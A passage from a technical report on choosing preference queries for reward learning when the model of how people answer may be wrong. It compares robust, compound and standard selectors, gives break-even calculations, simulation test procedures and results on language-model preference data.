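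Suppose the robot asks someone to consider only the distance from the person, and option A is better by 1 on that feature but worse by 1 on the distance from the laptop. Both features have a weight of 1. If the person follows the instruction, they choose A 73% of the time. If they consider both features anyway, they choose A half the time, and many such answers would push the estimated weight on the distance from the person toward zero.

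In Merker and colleagues' simulations, a user who hears an explanation ignores all other features, so the simulations don't test what happens when people only partly follow it. The explanations improved reward learning in a user study, so people probably follow them at least partly. The system could keep two response models, one in which the person follows the explanation and one in which they consider every feature, and update the probability of each.

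Du and colleagues' design for biased language-model judges goes further by estimating the suspected bias from the answers instead of fixing it in advance.

### Queries aimed at behaviour

Information gain rewards a system for learning every weight precisely, even a weight that rarely affects what it does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, aim at the behaviour that the rewards produce. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two reward functions are in practice, for example whether they rank a set of movements in the same order. The system then asks the query with the highest value of

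Σ_y E[P(y|w) P(y|w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(y|w)]

where y runs over the possible answers and E averages over weight vectors drawn independently from the current distribution. The sum is the expected similarity of two reward functions drawn at random after the answer arrives. In their experiments, this did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carry over to a new setting.

Ellis and colleagues assume that the designer knows the response model, but the formula would also work if each sampled weight vector came with its own response model. The function f would compare only the reward functions, so a query would not score higher merely for identifying the response model. The same is true of information gain about the weights alone.

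*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) has a similar aim for language models. It selects comparisons in advance, using a criterion tied to the performance of the model trained on them.

### Methods missing from reward learning

Nine topic searches of arXiv, a preprint server, found no reward-learning method that chooses queries by averaging over a list of response formulas, whether the formulas' weights are fixed or updated with the answers. They also found none that maximises the lowest efficiency over such a list, or that asks questions to find out which formula a person follows. The searches didn't cover journals or the wider web, so they may have missed examples.

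A neighbouring field does use discrimination queries. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) describes adaptive tests for finding which of four economic theories best explains a person's choices, and reports results for 11 people. Bıyık and colleagues cite it as an earlier use of information gain, but they use information gain to learn reward weights and take the response model as given.

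Worst-case methods for reward learning guard against uncertainty about things other than how people answer. Scheid and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any reward weights within their limits, provided that people's answers follow a logistic model. Go and Isaac tested their robust information gain on preference questions, but varied only the prior. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a worst-case method to train a reward model on about 400,000 existing comparisons, but doesn't choose new ones.

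*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) presents a worst-case method from operations research that does choose questions. The system asks a user a limited number of comparison questions before recommending an item. It keeps the set of all weights compatible with the answers, and chooses questions so that the recommended item will be as good as possible under the least favourable weights in the set. The method needs no response curve. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes its use with online participants in a study of how to prioritise COVID-19 patients.

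The method allows for inconsistent answers only when the user's preference between the two items is slight, and the logistic model already accounts for mistakes in such close comparisons. The method gives little protection against lapses, because a careless answer to an easy question could remove the true weights from the set.

Several recent methods drop the logistic assumption when they learn from answers. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a language model without assuming a known response curve, and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) does the same for reinforcement learning more generally. In operations research, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the noise scale instead of fixing it, together with the utility function.

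*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) comes closest to choosing comparisons without relying on the logistic model, although it ranks language models and doesn't learn a reward function. It estimates the probability that each model beats each other model, converts these probabilities to log-odds, and finds the scores whose differences best fit them. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, but A beats C with log-odds of 3. No scores fit all three exactly, and the best fit is 1.33 for A, 0 for B and −1.33 for C, however many times people compared each pair.

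A misspecified logistic fit does depend on those numbers. If people compared only A with B and B with C, it would put A ahead of C by 2, whereas the closest scores put A ahead by 2.67. Finding the closest scores, however, requires estimating the probability for every pair, which is feasible for a few dozen language models but not for a reward function that has to score new replies.

The table lists the methods in this report, the nearest use in reward learning or a related field, and what that use lacks.

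| Method | Nearest use | Missing part |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal design | Scheid and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues, Shen and colleagues | Any response model other than the logistic family |
| Expected information gain | Bıyık and colleagues, Merker and colleagues, Zhou and Biyik | Doubt about the form of the response model |
| Compound criterion over response models | None found; Zhao and Jun allow several curves | Using more than one curve at a time |
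| Maximin design | *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* | A worst case over response models |
| Discrimination design | *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* | Using the result to learn a reward function |
| Bayesian model averaging | Bıyık and colleagues, for unknown δ and β | Models with different forms, such as lapses |
| A larger model that includes the suspected error | Du and colleagues, for biased language-model judges | Errors made by people |
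| Cautious updating | Barlas and colleagues, for ratings of preference strength | Tests with yes-or-no comparisons |

### Why researchers rarely use the other methods

Computing time is a weak explanation when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. Bıyık and colleagues chose from 500,000 candidate queries using 100 sampled weight vectors. With four response models, that would take 200 million evaluations of the response formula, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. They warn that averaging over δ is much slower, but δ can take any value, and each sampled value needs its own set of weight vectors. Sampling 100 values of δ and 100 weight vectors for each gives 10,000 combinations, compared with 400 for a list of four models.

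Speed matters when a person is waiting for the next question, and Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study complained about the speed. A system that prepares its queries in batches has more time to choose them.

Neural reward models are a better explanation. A Gaussian distribution over a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers have had trouble computing information gain even for one response model. If they train several networks to measure uncertainty, each additional response model may require another set of networks. Zhou and Biyik's method reduces this problem, and so does learning only the network's last layer, as most of the D-optimal methods do.

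The large number of possible comparisons in language-model training adds computation, but doesn't rule out using a list of response models. With 100,000 prompts and 24 replies to each, there are 27.6 million possible pairs, but a designer can score a random sample of them. The simplified determinant is a more basic obstacle because it contains no response probabilities, so averaging it over several response curves wouldn't change the design. The designer would first have to restore the factor p(1 − p).

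A robot often can't ask enough questions to identify a response model. In Bıyık and colleagues' user study, each participant answered 15 questions per task for each selection method. Detecting a lapse rate of 0.1 takes about 220 answers even with the best design, so a robot would have to combine the answers of many users. Language-model developers have enough answers. One of the public datasets that Mukherjee and colleagues used has 161,000 comparisons. Lapse rates may vary between annotators, but a test on the combined answers could still show whether lapses are common.

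Some researchers may also expect a flexible reward model to compensate for the error. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* suggests that a Gaussian process, a flexible reward function, may capture real preferences more robustly. This is reasonable for interactions between features, because these are part of the reward function. In Woods and colleagues' experiment, leaving out an interaction did far more damage than choosing the wrong response curve, so a flexible reward model may well fix the more serious problem.

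Adding layers to the reward network can't, in general, make up for a wrong response curve. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and a person answers at random on a tenth of the questions. The person picks the better reply 84.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, and 93.4% of the time when they differ by 4. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds for the two smaller gaps add up to the log-odds for the larger one. Any reward function that reproduces the 84.3% for both smaller gaps therefore predicts 96.6% for the best reply against the worst, instead of 93.4%.

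This misfit appears only if people compare the same replies in several combinations. In the dataset with 161,000 comparisons, each question has just two replies. A flexible enough network could match the probability of each choice for every pair, and nobody could tell from the data that people lapse. But the network would learn a reward gap of 2.6 where the true gap is 4, and 1.7 where it is 2. A language model trained on these rewards would therefore give too little weight to the differences that matter most to people.

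## Testing a query selector and counting what robustness costs

A team considering one of these unused methods can estimate what it would gain or lose before querying real people. The team programs simulated people who answer in different ways, runs each method on them, and counts the queries each method uses. Below, a selector is any rule for choosing queries, including random choice, and a responder is a simulated person.

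### A test procedure

1. Create responders who follow each response model on the candidate list, with reward weights drawn from the prior.
2. Add responders whom none of the listed models describes.
3. List the selectors to compare: the standard one, the robust ones and random selection.
4. Let every selector question every responder, using the same simulated people each time.
5. Fit the same model to all the answers by the same method.
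6. Every few queries, record the error in the weights and the regret, and note how many queries each selector needs to reach a target.

Step 2 takes the most thought, because the test favours the robust selector if every responder comes from that selector's own list. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, provides some alternatives. Its myopic responders pay more attention to the end of a clip, others skip a question when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and others give the wrong answer with a fixed probability. *RIME* (2024), which uses the same family, also describes a responder who calls two clips equal when their rewards are close. Some of these may already be on the list under another name. For example, someone who reverses 5% of their answers behaves like someone who lapses and answers at random on 10% of questions, because a random answer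 matches the intended one half the time.

Responders who find very different options hard to compare are more difficult to handle. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists a noise setting in which the scale parameter shrinks exponentially with the distance between the options. In the one-feature example, this could make the effective reward gap proportional to x·exp(−x), which peaks at x = 1. Questions at x = 6, which are meant to be easy enough to reveal lapses, would then be among the hardest.

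Responders can also have reward functions of a shape the learner doesn't expect. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* tests a learner built for one kind of smooth function on three other kinds, including random neural networks. After 1,000 queries, the learner wrongly predicted between 6.4% and 7.7% of preferences for all four kinds. Leaving out features that mattered to the user harmed performance far more than adding irrelevant ones.

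Step 5 is there because a new method often changes both the questions and the way the system learns from the answers. In the preference task of Barlas and colleagues, random questions with cautious updating did about as well as the full robust method, which could only be learned by testing that combination. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) separates these two effects well. It first compares complete systems, then replaces its active selector with random sampling while keeping everything else fixed, and finally gives all the competing systems the same selector. If the team is also considering a new fitting method, it can repeat the whole test with each fitting method.

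Regret is the true reward of the best available option minus the true reward of the option that the learned reward function picks. It can be zero even when the weights are wrong, for example when lapses shrink them all by the same factor. In the earlier example, uneven shrinkage made the system prefer a gain of 1 on one feature to a gain of 1.5 on another, though both had a true weight of 1, so the regret is 0.5. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward function that finds the best of three replies has zero regret even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, which is a reason to record both measures.

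The choice of test questions can change the result more than the choice of selector. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the best selector needed 413 queries to get 90% of the test comparisons right when the test included many near-ties, but only about 50 when the test excluded small reward gaps. Selection by mutual information did better than random selection overall, but worse on the easiest comparisons and when users cared about the largest number of outcomes tested. A test should therefore report results separately for small, medium and large reward gaps.

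### Premium, saving and break-even probability

The premium is the number of extra queries that a robust selector needs when the standard response model is right. The saving is the number it spares when the standard model is wrong. If the standard model is wrong with probability q, the robust selector needs fewer queries on average when

q × saving > (1 − q) × premium

which means that q has to be greater than

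premium / (premium + saving)

In the four-model example, the standard design places every question at x = 2.4 and the compromise design at x = 1.4. The earlier efficiencies compare each design with the best one for the same model, but adding up queries across models requires a common target. The next table uses the same target for every model, a fixed percentage error in the weight, set so that the standard design needs 100 queries when its model is right.

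| True model | Standard design, x = 2.4 | Compromise design, x = 1.4 | Saving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, no lapses | 100 | 141 | none; the premium is 41 | – |
| Weight 1, lapses | 177 | 193 | −16 | never pays |
| Weight 2, no lapses | 235 | 104 | 131 | 24% |
| Weight 2, lapses | about 1,940 | 216 | about 1,720 | 2% |

If the three alternatives are equally likely, the average saving is 613 queries, and the compromise needs fewer queries on average when the standard model has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. But nearly all of that saving comes from the last row, and few teams would ask 1,940 questions. A team with a fixed number of queries would do better to compare percentage changes in the queries needed, by averaging logarithms as the compound criterion does. That raises the threshold from 6% to 26%. If all four models are equally likely, the standard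 model has a 75% chance of being wrong, so the compromise is better by both measures.

The second row has a negative saving because x = 1.4 mainly protects against a wrong guess about the weight. A designer who knows that the weight is 1 can guard against lapses by asking at x = 2.2. This takes one extra query per hundred if nobody lapses and saves ten per hundred if people do, so it lowers the expected number of queries when there is at least a 10% chance that people lapse.

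Guarding against interactions can require just as few extra queries. In Mao and Kessels' healthcare simulations, the compromise design had a premium of about 2 queries per hundred. It saved about 29 per hundred when both interactions were present at the larger size, so the break-even probability is about 6%. The premiums in the transport choice designs were also modest, at 14% or less.

These figures leave out bias. The simulation accounts for it automatically, but if the fitted model is wrong, some runs may never reach the target. Reporting how many runs fail to reach it is safer than filling them in by extrapolation, the method used in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*.

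Robustness can also add to the waiting time between questions. In Barlas and colleagues' ten-question preference task, the standard method took about 12 minutes of computing per question on eight processor cores, and the robust method took about 13. Random questions with cautious updating took 8 minutes because the updating itself was slow, and even that is longer than participants would wait between questions.

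### Active selection when the fitted model is wrong

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) followed most of this procedure in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They were interested in questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. For each setting, they simulated 50 people, who each answered 5 to 50 comparisons described by 3 to 15 features. One active selector chose the comparison closest to the current decision boundary, and the other used mutual information. They compared both with random selection, training the same kind of linear classifier on each selector's answers. They mainly measured the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons.

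| How the simulated people differed from the fitted model | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|
| Decision trees instead of weighted sums | Mutual information slightly better with many features; both similar or worse with few |
| Interactions between features | Better only when there were far fewer interactions than features |
| Features missing from the fitted model | The lead shrank as more features were missing |
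| Random noise added to each reward gap | Mutual information stayed ahead, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights that varied from question to question | No advantage at almost any noise level |

Active selection lost its lead over random selection as the mismatch grew, but it rarely fell far behind. This makes sense because the fitted model's best possible accuracy limits every selector, and better questions only help the system approach that limit sooner. Active selection suffered most clearly when people changed their minds. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it did no better than random selection for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse.

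The two kinds of noise in the table had different effects, and their formulas suggest a reason. Adding normal noise to the reward gap gives the probit model, under which larger differences make answers more reliable. Suppose instead that a person draws new weights for each question from a normal distribution with mean w and variance σ²/d for each of the d features. The probability of picking A is then

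Φ(√d · w·x / (σ‖x‖))

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature difference. Doubling every difference changes nothing, so a selector can't get clearer answers by choosing options that are further apart.

Keswani and colleagues did not test any robust selectors, so their results show when the standard ones stop helping, but not how much a robust one would lose or gain by comparison.

### Tests that vary only the parameters

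Liu and colleagues' method chooses the annotator along with the comparison. They tested it with incorrect values for each annotator's reliability, β. The true values were between 0 and 2, and during selection the system added a random amount between 0 and δ to each, with δ set to 1, 2 or 3. Performance remained stable.

This doesn't test the form of the response model. The simulated annotators still follow the logistic formula with their true β, and the error affects only which comparisons and annotators the system picks. The errors also all overstate how consistent people are, which is less harmful than understating it. In the one-weight example, assuming people are three times as consistent as they are gives an efficiency of 0.31, while assuming they are a third as consistent gives 0.09. Liu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to moderate errors in the reliabilities.

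The simulation would have been poorly suited to studying lapses anyway, because lapses barely change the answers to close comparisons. By its formulas, the reward gap between the two options averages about 0.27, so on a typical pair even an annotator with β = 2 picks the better option only about 63% of the time. A test of the model's form would need annotators who lapse, comparisons with large reward gaps, and a plain logistic fit.

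Walker and colleagues also varied a parameter, over a much wider range. The unknown was the value of time, the dollars a traveller would pay to save an hour. Their simulated travellers chose between two trips that took 30 to 72 minutes and cost $1 to $22. Walker and colleagues tested eight designs of 200 questions each at 15 true values between $0 and $100 an hour. Most of the optimised designs assumed about $20.

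The D-efficient design built for a value of time of $20 was among the best when the true value was between $10 and $30. It was the worst below $5 and above $40, and its estimates became very imprecise above $50. Averaging over a prior with a standard deviation of $6 did not change the $50 limit, but a standard deviation of $12 raised it to about $80. Random questions also had a limit of about $80, without any assumption about the value of time. Above $50, the most robust design was an even spread of questions with those where one trip was both faster and cheaper removed.

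Using the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 answers to estimate the value of time, then optimising the remaining questions, was no more robust overall than a single round. It did better when the value of time was extreme but worse when it was moderate. This is stronger evidence against updating only once than against adaptive designs in general, since Walker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeated updating did as well as a design built on the true values.

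Random questions were robust to a wrong parameter, but they weren't tested against a wrong formula, because all the simulated travellers followed the logistic model. Random selection without the obvious questions is still a strong baseline that takes little computation, and it belongs in step 3. A team worried about lapses should keep some of the obvious questions.

### Tests on language-model data

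Recent tests on language-model data disagree about whether active selection helps. Shen and colleagues found that selection by Fisher information did better than other methods across several open models and datasets, and better still when the system could compare replies to different prompts. Zhao and Jun report consistent improvements over earlier active methods on real preference data.

Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset with about 42,000 comparisons derived from people's ratings of replies. With 5,000 answers collected in batches of 50, their method got 90.6% of comparisons right on an easy set of general instructions, compared with 79.0% for random selection. On the coding tests, its lead over random selection was never more than about 5 percentage points, and in one of them, with batches of 100, random selection did better, with 59.7% right compared with 58.6%.

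In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, using answers from AI judges. Active selection made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. But on a harmlessness task, the weakest model sometimes collapsed when trained on random comparisons, losing 10 to 12 percentage points on average on standard benchmarks. Active selection prevented this collapse.

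Oh and colleagues' selector may be part of the explanation. It picks the prompts whose replies are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, and pairs with large gaps are a poor choice in the one-weight example. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method. They also measured the quality of the final language model, while most of the favourable results are for reward model accuracy. A better reward model may not much improve a language model that already needs little correction.

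None of these tests compares selectors under different response models, so they can't show what robustness costs or saves.

### What simulated people cannot show

A simulated person makes only the errors that someone programmed. Real people get tired, learn what they want while answering, and may react to the order of the questions. The probability q in the break-even formula also has to come from data on people, because simulations don't show how common each kind of error is. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which people answered the same six comparisons in each of ten daily sessions. On some comparisons, people departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. They did so more often on questions they found difficult, so much of this variation probably didn't come from lapses.

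The German coastal survey comes closest to a human test of a robust design, since it randomly assigned people to a design for utility or a mixed one. But nobody knows those people's true weights, so the survey can't be used to tell which design estimated them better. The 2025 work on soft and hard bounds includes a user study because rule-based simulation misses some effects. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* has no human trials yet.

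A test with people can measure how well each fitted model predicts their answers, instead of how close it comes to their true weights. The team assigns people at random to a selector, ends every session with the same kind of randomly chosen comparisons, and checks how many of those answers each model predicts. Reliably telling 80% accuracy from 75% takes roughly 1,090 such answers per selector, or about 55 people with 20 each, and more if people differ widely. Repeating a few questions shows the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people depart from their usual choice 15% of the time, no reward function can predict more than 85% of their answers to those questions.

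### Efficiencies at 20 to 50 queries

D-efficiency describes the precision of estimates after many answers. A robot's user may give only 20, and with so few the estimate can fail. If every question has the same feature difference and the person always picks the better option, the logistic fit has no finite estimate, because a larger weight always fits better. The table gives the chance of this when nobody lapses.

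| True weight | All queries at | No mistakes in 20 answers | No mistakes in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 2.4 | 18% | 1% |
| 1 | x = 1.4 | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | x = 2.4 | 85% | 66% |
| 2 | x = 1.4 | 31% | 5% |

For a weight of 1, nearly one in five 20-answer sessions at x = 2.4 gives no usable estimate, even though x = 2.4 is clearly better by efficiency and x = 1.4 would need 41 more queries per hundred. For a weight of 2, two-thirds of 50-question sessions at x = 2.4 would fail, although judging by its efficiency of 0.42, it would just need a bit more than twice as many queries. A prior on the weights keeps the estimate finite, but in sessions that would otherwise fail, the prior largely determines the estimate's size.

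The efficiencies therefore understate the value of moderate questions in short sessions. The team should test with the number of queries it plans to ask and report the median error, since a few failed sessions can make the average meaningless.

### Signs of trouble in a live session

Some movement in the model probabilities is normal, and one mistake on an easy question can raise the probability of the lapse model from 50% to 98%. Repeated reversals are more worrying. Suppose two models start with equal probability, and one of them is right, along with its prior on the weights. The chance that the odds against it ever reach 20 to 1 during a session is then at most 1 in 20, however the system picks its questions. If the odds reach 20 to 1 for one model and later 20 to 1 for the other, probably neither is right, or the person has changed their mind.

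The system can check for errors that grow with the reward gap by grouping the answers by predicted gap and comparing the number of mistakes in each group with the number the fitted model predicts. In the earlier design with equal shares at x = 1, 2.4 and 6, a person who lapses on a tenth of the questions makes mistakes on 5.2% of the easiest ones, while the plain logistic fit predicts 2.1%. In 50 easy questions, that is about three mistakes when the fit predicts one, which could be chance. In 200, it is about ten when the fit predicts four, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Few people will answer 200 easy questions, so this check usually requires combining sessions.

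To check whether active selection does worse than random selection, a system with many users can give some of them only random questions and the rest actively selected ones, then compare how well the two groups' fitted models predict randomly chosen comparisons. With one user, it can mix in some random questions, leave them out of the fit, and check whether the model predicts them as accurately as its probabilities imply. If those probabilities imply 90% accuracy and the model gets 75% right, it is overconfident, even if it predicts the answers to actively selected questions well.

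If errors grow with the reward gap, the team can add a lapse rate to the fitted model and keep asking some easy questions to estimate that rate. If errors depend on a combination of features, it can add an interaction term for those features. Until it finds the cause, it can choose questions at random, so that the selection doesn't depend on the fitted model.
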